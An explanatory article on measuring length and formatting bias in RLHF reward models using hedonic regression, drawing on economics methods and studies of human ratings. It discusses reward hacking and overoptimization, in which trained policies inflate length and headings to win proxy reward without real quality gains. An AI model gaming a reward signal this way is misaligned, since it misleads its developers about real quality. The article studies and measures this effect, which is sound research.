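# Separating length from quality in reward models with hedonic regression

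## Reward models, length and the idea of a hedonic price

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, called the score or reward, which should track how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots and other language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. A newer kind of training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Reward models are used for many of the tasks where answers can't be checked this way, and Lambert says RLHF mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are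 hard to quantify.

Reward models often give higher scores to longer responses and to responses with more headings and lists. Some of that extra reward may be deserved. Economists use hedonic regression to split the price of a house or a computer into prices for its characteristics, and the same arithmetic can split a score into amounts for length, style and substance. Few papers on reward models use the word "hedonic", but most run such a regression under another name or without naming it.

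### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The label usually comes from a person, though some datasets take it from upvotes on a website or from a stronger model. People disagree about which response is better. When Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons of summaries at OpenAI, their researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs. So the standard method, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, treats each choice as a matter of probability. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂),

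P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that the higher-scoring response should win about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Developers usually build the network by adding a final layer with one output to an existing language model. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over all pairs, which raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's.

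This formula uses only within-prompt differences, meaning differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt changes no probability, so the useful information is in these differences. The formula also has no term for the reason a response won. If labelers chose the longer response somewhat more than half the time, a network can lower its training loss by giving longer responses higher scores, whether the labelers liked the length itself or something that came with it.

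### Optimizing a policy against the score

The language model under training is called the policy. A reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from it, scores them, and makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained on

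R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the second term. Averaged over responses, that term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model has seen, and it also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

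The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form: π*(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as a starting point. If one response scores d points above another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of exp(d/β). With the paper's β of 0.005, a 0.01-point lead multiplies the odds by about seven. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but the formula shows why a small, steady bonus for length can matter.

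Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it needs no training. Its KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 4.5 at n = 256, which lets researchers compare it with reinforcement learning by KL divergence.

To measure how optimization affects real quality, experimenters use a gold reward, which is a stronger reward model or judge that stands in for the truth. They call the reward model under test the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) plotted gold reward against KL divergence for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Past some divergence, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization. Best-of-n reaches this point at a lower divergence than reinforcement learning. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling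 laws for reward optimization*, fitted a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy.

The KL penalty is only a partial remedy. In the 2022 experiments, it did not measurably increase gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that gold reward leveled off instead of collapsing, and attributes this to the penalty. The two findings are consistent if the penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not improve the direction it moves in.

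### How length bias came to light

Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 2020. Their trained models wrote longer summaries, and when they controlled for length, the share of comparisons in which people preferred those summaries to human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. They treated length as a confounder to adjust for, and for some years other researchers mostly did the same.

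Two papers from 2023 studied the link between length and reward directly. In one of them, *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) used an ordinary reward model to score 4,000 responses from a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Scores rose strongly with length. Because the responses had not been optimized for reward, the pattern had to come from the reward model or from real differences in quality, and a plot of score against length cannot separate the two.

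Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, went further and asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer responses. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: web questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and general dialogue (RLCD). On WebGPT the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then sorted responses from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much reward had risen within each bin. This within-bin gain was 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% should be treated with some caution, because training had lengthened the WebGPT responses so much that few bins held many responses from both before and after. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept lengths closer together, the share was still small, at 15%.

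Singhal and colleagues also dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, up to a target. A simulated judge preferred the resulting responses to those of the original model 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. They warn that the judge may itself favor length, but one control suggests that this bias doesn't fully explain the result. When they sampled eight responses from the original model and kept the longest, the WebGPT responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained for length won 56% with shorter responses, averaging 118 tokens. They guess that the KL penalty ruled out repetition and rambling, so the easiest way left to write more was to be more descriptive.

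These models were small by today's standards, but responses still grow longer during training. In one of the 2026 experiments in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

### Why length is a hard case

Rewarding length can be defensible, unlike rewarding spelling mistakes, because a longer answer has room for more useful content. A 40-word summary can cover points that a 25-word one must leave out, and Stiennon and colleagues remark that finding the right trade-off between brevity and coverage is part of the task.

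*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows both sides of this in a single training run, where the reward came from a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Longer responses satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but they also made more factual claims, each with some chance of being wrong. Items that required something to be absent had almost no relation to length. A rubric made mostly of things to include will therefore favor long answers, even if nobody intended that.

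*JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to assess quality, also had difficulty separating length from quality. Its outputs came in three grades of intended quality, and in all 30 tasks the better grade was also longer on average. The researchers then generated new outputs with requested word counts meant to reverse the order of length, and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again. Their decomposition still could not separate a bias toward length from substantive quality. An output rewritten to a new length has usually gained or lost content as well.

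To tell whether a reward model favors length itself, one needs to estimate how its score changes with length when the other features that come with length are held constant. A raw correlation between score and length can't show this, because it also reflects the effects of those features.

### Where hedonic prices come from

A house sells for a single price, with no separate prices for its bedrooms, garden or distance to the station. But if houses with a fourth bedroom sell for $30,000 more than otherwise identical three-bedroom houses, the implicit price of the fourth bedroom is $30,000. With sales of enough different houses, a regression can estimate the implicit price of each characteristic at once.

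The name comes from the car industry. In *Hedonic Price Indexes With Automotive Examples* (1939), Court, an economist at the Automobile Manufacturers Association, complained that the official price index for one leading make had risen 45% in ten years, while list prices of comparable body types had fallen by 9% to 16% and the cars had become much better. Court proposed regressing car prices on specifications. If two cars differ only in their engines, and the one with 20 more horsepower costs $30 more, each extra horsepower costs $1.50. The word "hedonic" referred to utilitarian philosophy, since the index should reflect what a car adds to its owner's welfare.

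Court also gave a simplified example in which each additional 1,000 pounds of weight went with a doubling of a car's price. Buyers don't want weight for its own sake, and Court expected a complete analysis to give it a negative price. Weight stood in for size, comfort and equipment, which the regression left out. Word count can stand in for completeness in the same way.

The method then went almost unused for twenty years, partly because regressions of that size were so laborious on the calculators of the day, as Goodman (1998) recounts in *Andrew Court and the Invention of Hedonic Price Analysis*. Griliches (1961) revived it in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, with horsepower, weight and length as the main characteristics. He acknowledged that a characteristic need not be desirable in itself, so long as it goes along with something that is. He also acknowledged that an implicit price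 does not show whether buyers are "right" to pay it. Suppose that garments with one union label sell for 5% more than plain ones, and garments with three labels for 15% more. The regression predicts a premium of about 10% for two labels, even if laboratory tests find no difference in the cloth.

The theory came later. Lancaster's *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966) assumed that people have preferences over characteristics and value goods for the characteristics they carry. Rosen's *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (1974) modeled a market where such buyers trade with sellers who choose what to build. In the model, a good is a list of characteristics z = (z₁, …, zₙ) with market price p(z), and the implicit price of characteristic i is the slope of p as zᵢ increases. Rosen saw no reason to expect a constant slope, because buyers cannot separate and recombine a good's characteristics.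 For example, two six-foot cars are no substitute for one twelve-foot car. He also warned that people can learn less about what buyers want from these slopes than they tend to assume.

### Reading a score as a price

For a reward model, the response corresponds to the house, its measurable attributes (word count, number of headings, correctness) to the house's characteristics, and the score to the price. The attribute price is the change in reward associated with one more unit of an attribute, with the other measured attributes held fixed. Saying that a reward model "pays" for length means only that the attribute price of length is positive.

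Few papers explicitly connect reward models to hedonic prices. Wang and colleagues, in the forecasting paper, cite Rosen and treat a reward model as a set of prices. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) ran a hedonic regression on AI-written text, using hypothetical bids from 117 people instead of a reward model's scores, and found no significant premium for beauty. Ratings of clarity and prose quality were so closely correlated that readers seemed to perceive one overall quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) regressed people's ratings of AI responses on features of the text, without calling the regression hedonic, and found that length had the strongest association with the ratings.

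The analogy fails in one important way, because no market sets a reward model's scores. Rosen's prices settle where the amounts that sellers offer match the amounts that buyers want, so they depend on both tastes and production costs. A reward model's scores come from a network fitted to past comparisons. A car priced too high for what it offers should lose sales, and Griliches suggested checking for that. When a reward model scores headings too highly, the policy produces more of them, and the reward for headings stays the same until somebody changes the reward model.

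The missing market also brings an advantage. A reward model will score any text, so researchers can edit a response and score it again, whereas a housing economist can't remove a bedroom from a house and watch the same buyer bid again. Wang and colleagues delete the headings from a response, keep every other character, and record the drop in score. The change in reward from such an edit is the counterfactual price. They could not find the price of length this way, because a response can't be shortened while keeping all its words. Regression is therefore still useful even when the reward model is available to query.

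None of these prices is a verdict. A reward model may pay for length because longer answers in its training data really were better. To find the part that is unearned, one needs a second measure of quality on the same scale. Wang and colleagues, in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, standardize both rewards against one set of responses and call the proxy reward minus the gold reward "rent". The excess price applies the same subtraction to a single attribute:

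excess price = price under the reward model − price under the better measure of quality.

If, to take invented numbers, 100 more words go with increases of 0.30 standard deviations in proxy reward and 0.10 in gold reward, the excess price of length is 0.20 per 100 words, and the gold reward supports the remaining third of the proxy's price. A reward model's price for length or style is therefore different from its excess price, and an estimate of the excess can be no better than the gold reward used to calculate it. Wang and colleagues had some grounds for trusting their gold reward, which scored the shorter response higher in 55.6% of their training pairs and matched the choices of judges from an unrelated model family on about 86% of a calibration set. But any bias toward length that the proxy and gold rewards share cancels in the subtraction, so an excess price near zero may mean only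 that both have the same bias.

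## Writing a reward score as a sum of attribute prices

An excess price is the difference between two attribute prices, and each of those prices is a coefficient in a regression. In the forecasting paper, Wang and colleagues write the reward as

r(x, y) = a(x) + p₁f₁(x, y) + … + p_K f_K(x, y) + e(x, y).

Here fₖ(x, y) is the amount of attribute k in response y to prompt x, and pₖ is the price of that attribute. The prompt effect a(x) is the same for all responses to a given prompt. The remainder e(x, y) is the part of the score that the other terms do not account for.

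Suppose a reward model adds 0.40 to a response's score per log word (one unit of the natural logarithm of word count), 0.05 per heading, and 0.80 for a correct answer. An analyst who didn't know these prices would collect several responses to each of many prompts, measure their attributes, score them, and use ordinary least squares to find the prices and prompt effects that minimize the sum of squared remainders. The remainders are uncorrelated with every measured attribute in the sample, even if the regression omits something important, so the analyst can't detect omitted quality by looking for such a correlation.

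The part of the reward that the regression leaves unexplained can be large. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regressed reward on a judge's harmfulness score in three training environments. That score alone explained 65% of the variation in reward in one environment and 5% in another, and simple features of the text explained a sizeable part of the rest.

### Why each prompt needs its own constant

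Bradley-Terry training uses only the score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the overall level of the scores for each prompt is arbitrary. A regression without prompt effects would assign differences in that level to whichever attributes happen to vary between prompts.

Suppose one prompt asks for a capital city and another asks for the causes of a war. Two answers to the first prompt have 10 and 20 words and score 3.00 and 3.28. Two answers to the second have 300 and 600 words and score 1.00 and 1.28. Doubling the length adds 0.28 under either prompt, so the price of length is 0.40 per unit of log word count (0.40 × ln 2 ≈ 0.28). But a regression that pools the four answers gives length a negative price, because the prompt with long answers has lower scores overall.

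Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt changes the coefficients of a pooled regression, but not the policy that maximizes reward under a KL penalty. A pooled coefficient can therefore change a lot while the policy's incentives stay the same.

To remove the prompt effects, the analyst subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and from every attribute:

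r − r̄(x) = p₁(f₁ − f̄₁(x)) + … + p_K(f_K − f̄_K(x)) + e − ē(x).

Subtracting each prompt's average removes a(x), which is the same for every response to that prompt. Each prompt needs at least two responses, and a prompt whose responses all have the same length adds nothing to the estimate of the length price.

The regression in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* has a constant for each conversation, in which one person rated up to four responses to the same opening message. This constant removes the effects of the prompt and of how generously the person rates in general. The regression also has constants for the model that wrote the response and for the response's position on the screen. The drawback of the model constants is that they discard the evidence from some models usually writing more than others.

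In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges tended to give higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. Across writers, however, three sets of answers averaging about 230 characters and three averaging about 520 had nearly equal mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868. The paper concludes that longer answers to the same question usually covered more of the grading criteria, and that their higher scores reflected this coverage. Prompt effects remove differences between prompts, but not differences in quality between answers to the same prompt.

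### Logarithms and standard deviations

Length usually enters the regression as a logarithm because the same number of extra words matters more in a short answer than in a long one. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example that answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are not. A logarithm counts equal ratios as equal differences, so with a coefficient of 0.40 on log word count, doubling the length adds 0.40 × log 2 = 0.277 to the score at any starting length, and a 10% increase adds about 0.04. The implicit price of one more word is 0.40 divided by the current word count, so it falls from 0.004 at 100 words to 0.001 at 400. Rosen's remark that implicit prices need not be constant therefore applies here, even though the equation looks linear.

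Li and colleagues instead use the difference in length divided by the sum of the two lengths. For answers of similar length, this is almost exactly half the difference in the logarithms of the lengths. For 40 and 20 tokens, it is 0.333, against 0.347 for half the log difference. The two measures diverge when one answer is many times longer than the other, because the ratio can never exceed 1 and the log difference has no upper limit.

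Counts of headings or list items are often zero, and zero has no logarithm, so *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* uses log(1 + count). With this formula, the first heading adds about five times as much to the score as the seventh, whereas in the imaginary reward model above, each heading adds 0.05.

Analysts often also divide each attribute by its standard deviation, so that its coefficient is the change in score per standard deviation of the attribute. This allows a rough comparison between attributes with different units, such as words and headings, but it also makes the coefficient depend on how much the attribute varies in the sample. If half the answers in a sample are correct, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5, and its price of 0.80 becomes a standardized coefficient of 0.40. If 95% are correct, the standard deviation is 0.22 and the coefficient is 0.17. A correct answer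 adds 0.80 to the score in both cases, so a small standardized coefficient for correctness may mean only that almost every answer in the sample was correct.

Standardizing the reward solves a different problem: reward models have different scales. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment* standardized reward to compare coefficients across its environments. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the proxy's raw scores had a standard deviation of 2.161, so a raw price of 0.40 would become 0.185 standard deviations. An excess price also requires this step. However, a standardized score no longer converts directly into odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of one raw point implies a 73% chance of winning, while a lead of one standard deviation on that proxy implies about 90%.

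### The pairwise version

Many datasets record only which of two responses somebody preferred. The same prices can still be estimated from these choices. Subtracting the equation for y₂ from the equation for y₁ gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = p₁Δf₁ + … + p_KΔf_K + Δe,

where Δ means the value for y₁ minus the value for y₂. Both responses have the same prompt effect, so a(x) − a(x) = 0. If the attributes capture the systematic part of the choice, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

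P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(p₁Δf₁ + … + p_KΔf_K),

which is a logistic regression on differences in attributes. Its coefficients are in log-odds, the same scale as the raw scores of a reward model trained on such choices.

In logistic regression, unlike a regression on scores, the size of the coefficients depends on how consistently the labelers choose. If two groups of labelers have the same tastes but one often chooses at random, all the coefficients will be larger for the consistent group. Ratios of prices are safer to compare because rescaling doesn't change them. In the imaginary reward model, the price of correctness would still be twice the price of a log word.

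Li and colleagues applied the pairwise form to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The usual ranking there comes from a Bradley-Terry regression with one strength coefficient per model. They added differences in length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression, so that each model's coefficient represents what voters like about its answers beyond those four attributes. This makes it a hedonic regression in which the model's identity is a proxy for all quality not measured directly.

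*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a similar regression to an automatic judge's choices between each model's answers and those of a baseline model. The inputs are the instruction, the model and the difference in length, as *RainbowPO* (2024) explains. With the length difference set to zero, the regression predicts what the judge would have preferred at equal length. An instruction's difficulty would cancel if it entered by itself, as any prompt effect does. It doesn't cancel here because it is multiplied by a difference between the two models, so one model can do relatively better on hard instructions.

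### Which variation in length counts

The phrase "with the other attributes held fixed" suggests that the analyst has found responses that differ in length and nothing else. Usually there are none. Regression does something else, described by the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. Frisch and Waugh proved it for time trends in 1933, and Lovell extended it to any set of variables in 1963. To get the length price from a regression with many attributes, one can

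1. regress log length on all the other attributes and the prompt effects, and keep the residual, which is the part of length that they do not predict;
2. regress the score on that residual alone.

The slope in the second step exactly equals the length coefficient of the full regression. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds in any dataset, whatever the true relationship between length and reward.

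Four correct answers to one prompt, scored by the imaginary reward model, show what the theorem means. Scores are relative to answer A.

| Answer | Words | Headings | Log words beyond what headings predict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | −0.347 | 0.000 |
| B | 200 | 0 | +0.347 | 0.277 |
| C | 200 | 4 | −0.347 | 0.477 |
| D | 400 | 4 | +0.347 | 0.755 |

Regressing score on log length alone gives a slope of 0.54, which is too high because the answers with headings are also longer. In the second step of the theorem, using the residual amounts to comparing A with B and C with D. Within each pair, headings stay the same and length doubles, so log length rises by 0.693. The score rises by 0.277, which gives a slope of 0.277/0.693 = 0.40. The comparison between A and D, which differ most in length, does not itself affect the price.

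Headings predict half of the variation in log length in this small dataset, and least squares does not use that half to estimate the price of either attribute. In real data the unused share can be much larger, and the estimated price then depends on unusual responses, such as long answers without headings. If headings predicted length perfectly, the residual would be zero everywhere and the data could not determine a separate price for length.

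*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* deliberately treats the shared variation differently from least squares. If a weak model always wrote short answers, its poor results would coincide perfectly with short length, and its developer could exploit the length correction to raise its ranking. The regression therefore includes a regularization term, a penalty on large coefficients, set up so that the model's own coefficient accounts for poor performance first and length accounts only for what is left. This safeguard is sensible for a public ranking, but in an audit of a reward model it would tend to understate the length price, because it assigns the shared part to another term.

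### A wrong answer that outscores a correct one

Once we know the prices, we can use the pairwise equation to divide the difference between any two scores into parts. Suppose the imaginary reward model scores a wrong answer with 400 words and six headings, and a correct answer with 100 words and no headings.

| Attribute | Price | Wrong answer minus correct answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
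| Log words | 0.40 | log 400 − log 100 = 1.386 | +0.555 |
| Headings | 0.05 | 6 | +0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | −1 | −0.80 |
| Total | | | +0.055 |

The wrong answer scores higher by about 0.055. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this lead corresponds to a predicted probability of only 51% that people will prefer the wrong answer. But best-of-n sampling keeps whichever response has the higher score, however small the lead. Correctness has the largest price of the three attributes, but length and formatting together outweigh it, and a policy can add both whether or not its answer is correct.

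The prices also imply how much extra length offsets an error. Without headings, a wrong answer would have to be exp(0.80/0.40) = 7.4 times as long as the correct one to get the same score, or about 739 words against 100. With six headings, it would need about 349 words. These figures ignore each answer's remainder, and even a small difference between remainders could reverse a lead of 0.055.

If a gold reward, which measures quality better, also rose by 0.40 per log word, the excess price of length would be zero, and the table would describe a trade-off found in both rewards.

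### Splitting the gap between two groups

The same arithmetic works for averages. Suppose training raises a policy's average log word count by 1.0, its average number of headings from one to five, and its share of correct answers from 60% to 65%. At the prices above, length adds 0.40 to the mean score, headings add 0.20 and correctness adds 0.04. If the mean score rose by 0.64, these three attributes account for the whole increase, and correctness accounts for about 6% of it.

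In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues made a calculation of this kind for rent, the proxy reward minus the gold reward. They compared three training runs with different random seeds, at the same prompt and training step, and estimated the slope of rent on log length. They then multiplied the slope by the growth in log length over training. In the pairing of policy and reward model where responses grew most, almost fourfold, log length rose by 1.36, which accounted for 30% of the increase in rent. In the other three pairings, the share was between 14% and 22%. They note that the estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting, so part of the 30% may come from headings and lists.

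Economists call the general method the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, who each published it in 1973; Oaxaca used it to study the difference in pay between men and women. The analyst fits a separate regression to each group. For groups A and B, with average attributes f̄ₖ, prices pₖ and average constants c, the gap in mean scores is

r̄ᴬ − r̄ᴮ = Σₖ pₖᴬ(f̄ₖᴬ − f̄ₖᴮ) + [cᴬ − cᴮ + Σₖ (pₖᴬ − pₖᴮ)f̄ₖᴮ].

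The first sum is the explained part, which comes from differences in attributes. The part in brackets is the unexplained part, which comes from differences in prices and constants. One can just as well value the differences in attributes at group B's prices:

r̄ᴬ − r̄ᴮ = Σₖ pₖᴮ(f̄ₖᴬ − f̄ₖᴮ) + [cᴬ − cᴮ + Σₖ (pₖᴬ − pₖᴮ)f̄ₖᴬ].

Both equations are exact, but they usually give different answers. Suppose the price of length is 0.40 among the responses from before training and only 0.10 among the longer responses from after training. Length then explains 0.40 of the 0.64 gap at the earlier prices but only 0.10 at the later prices, which adds the other 0.30 to the unexplained part.

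The choice of reference regression can reverse a conclusion. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, studied deaths among intensive-care patients with moderately elevated heart rates. Mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With the women's regression as the reference, measurements at admission explained 2.1 points of the gap. With the men's regression, they explained −0.7 points, an estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, the two references gave opposite signs for at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets when the model was linear regression, but the conflicting signs were significant at the 5% level in only two. More flexible models did worse, and a pretrained transformer gave opposite signs in 76. Quintero and colleagues advise reporting both versions and warn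 against averaging them, because an average hides any disagreement about the sign.

Male and female hospital patients may really differ in how a given blood pressure affects their chance of survival, but a reward model applies the same network to both groups of responses. If its estimated prices differ between the groups by more than sampling error, the regression has the wrong functional form or omits a characteristic. When two reward models score the same responses, such as a proxy and a gold reward, the attributes are identical, so the explained part of the gap is zero and the whole gap comes from prices and constants.

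### Choosing a functional form

The simplest choice is to make the score linear in words or characters. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gave models three prompts that called for different degrees of verbosity, then fitted a line to the average score and average length under each. Changing length through the prompt helps because the variation then does not depend only on which answers a model made long. But three averages provide little information about curvature, and a straight line assumes that the thousandth character is worth as much as the first.

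That assumption matters most outside the range of the data. The imaginary reward model scores a 400-word answer 0.555 higher than a 100-word answer with the same other attributes. A straight line through those two points has a slope of 0.00185 per word, so it predicts a further increase of 2.2 from 400 to 1,600 words. The true increase is 0.555 again. Since training tends to make responses longer, the original sample often lacks the lengths of most interest.

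A logarithm avoids this error, but it can only rise or only fall as length increases, so it cannot represent a reward model that favors longer responses up to 500 words and penalizes length afterwards. Local regression can, because it fits a separate weighted line around each length, giving the most weight to responses of similar length, and joins the results into a curve. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses a version called LOWESS to estimate how reward varies with length, then subtracts the curve as a correction. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small network for the same purpose. The network's only input is an encoding of the response's length, and it is trained to produce outputs that correlate with the reward model's score.

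Both methods are flexible about the shape of the curve, but length is their only input. The curve therefore includes whatever the reward model pays for headings, detail and correctness, to the extent that these go along with length. In the four-answer example it would reproduce the misleading slope of 0.54. An analyst who wants a flexible price can keep the other terms and replace only the length term:

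r(x, y) = a(x) + g(length) + Σₖ pₖfₖ(x, y) + e(x, y),

where g is a curve estimated from the data and the sum covers the attributes other than length.

A sum of separate terms also assumes that the value of one attribute does not depend on another. Wang and colleagues tested this assumption by deleting formatting from 18,537 responses. Removing headers and bold text lowered the proxy's score by 0.174 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.028. Removing all of them lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum of the separate losses. Headers and bold text therefore added 0.174 to the score when a response kept its list markers and 0.457 when it had lost them. The two kinds of formatting act as substitutes, since having one kind raises the score much more than adding the second. Part of the difference may come from the editing procedure, because the joint deletion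 also merged the lines of each list into a paragraph, while the single deletions kept the line breaks.

To represent this, the regression needs an interaction term, h·fₐ·f_b, which multiplies two attributes. A negative h means that each attribute adds less to the score when the other is present. Prompt attributes can enter in the same way. Prompt length by itself cancels out of comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but its product with response length does not. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people gave more weight to response length for longer prompts and in conversations about controversial topics. A single price for length averages over these differences.

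Each added curve or interaction takes more data to estimate, and with enough of them the prices become hard to interpret. A simple regression is still a reasonable summary if it is clear what range it covers. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's linear reliance on a set of attributes as the coefficients of the best linear approximation under an audit distribution, the fixed set of responses used for testing. They stress that these coefficients depend on the responses as well as the reward model, so the same model can have different ones on the responses of a trained policy. For the imaginary reward model, a straight line from 100 to 400 words gives a price of 0.18 per 100 words, while one from 400 to 1,600 words gives 0.05.

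## What regressions on ratings and votes have found

Most large regressions on response attributes use human ratings, human votes or an automatic judge's choices rather than a reward model's scores. They are still relevant because reward models learn from such ratings and votes.

### Length in people's ratings

The fullest regression on human ratings is in Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people talked with chatbots and rated the answers from 1 to 100. The regression covers 29,347 answers that 21 models gave to the opening messages of 7,978 conversations. It includes twelve attributes and the constants for conversation, model and screen position described earlier.

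Seven of the twelve attributes are meant to measure qualities that participants had been asked about in a survey, such as relevance and safety. The other five, including length, were not in the survey. The table gives the main coefficients, in rating points per within-conversation standard deviation of the attribute.

| Attribute | Measure | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Log word count | 5.56 |
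| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Refusal language | Phrases such as "as an AI" or "I cannot answer" | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Lines with list markers, headings or bold text | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of defects such as repetition or a missing ending | 1.58 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Caution | Warnings and caveats | 0.05 |

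Length has the largest coefficient, at 5.56 points, about 1.5 times that of relevance. Its standard error is 0.31, so sampling error is not a serious worry. But 5.56 points is modest next to the typical gap of 52 points between the best and worst ratings in a conversation. The model and position constants alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve attributes raised this only to 25.6%. The remaining variation is noise or comes from something the regression doesn't measure.

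The regression doesn't measure whether an answer was correct. Its closest measure is informational density, which only counts numbers and capitalized words. The coefficient on length may therefore partly reflect correct or complete content that tends to come with length. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, and a cap on generation cut off about 13% of them mid-sentence. The coherence measure counts a missing ending as a defect, so the regression attributes the effect of the cutoff to coherence. The coefficient on length applies to answers with the same number of defects.

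### Two answers from the same model

In later turns of the conversations, participants rated two samples from a single model. In these pairs the coefficient on length fell to 1.84, with a standard error of 0.16. Chen and colleagues also used the coefficients from the first turn to predict which of the two samples each participant would prefer. The predictions were correct for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

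The check rules out the explanation that people only seem to like length because better models write more. The first regression included a constant for each model, but that removed only the model's average quality. A model that is especially strong on one topic may still write longer and better answers on it than other models do. Comparing two samples from the same model holds its ability on the topic constant, and the longer sample still tended to get the higher rating.

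The fall in the coefficient on length was mostly not specific to length. The coefficient on relevance fell by about as much, from 3.69 to 1.12, and the penalty for refusal language shrank from 2.14 to 0.81. The fall therefore does not show that a third of the original coefficient on length reflected length and two thirds reflected quality. Two samples from one model tend to resemble each other, which gives people less reason to rate them differently, and later turns also involve different requests. The remaining coefficient of 1.84 does not isolate length either, because two samples from the same model can differ in content, and the longer one may include a second example or an extra step of explanation.

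### Perceived accuracy and requests for brevity

After each conversation, participants judged their top-rated first answer on several qualities, including whether it was "factual and informative". They tended to rate longer answers as more factual. Each additional standard deviation in the length difference between the chosen answer and its rivals was associated with a factuality rating 0.09 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.01 for informational density. When the regression used the chosen answer's own attributes instead of its differences from the rivals, the estimates were 0.16 for length and zero for density.

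Participants may have mistaken length for a sign that an answer was well informed. But the survey item combined "factual" with "informative", and longer answers usually contain more information. The study had no independent fact-check, so it's unclear how much of the association was justified.

People also differed in how much they valued length. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback and found at least one request for brevity from 7% of them and at least one request for more detail from 24%. For each conversation, they calculated the share of the participant's other conversations with a request for brevity, minus the share with a request for detail. A one-standard-deviation increase in this net share was associated with a length price 0.78 points lower. By linear extrapolation, the length price would be about zero for a person who asked for brevity in all their other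 conversations. The relationship was weaker but still clear when they used only earlier conversations.

So some of the variation in the weight on length reflects tastes people can put into words. This conclusion is tentative because requests showed no detectable relationship with the weight on length in the same conversation, and the search rules caught only about a fifth of the requests a human coder would have found.

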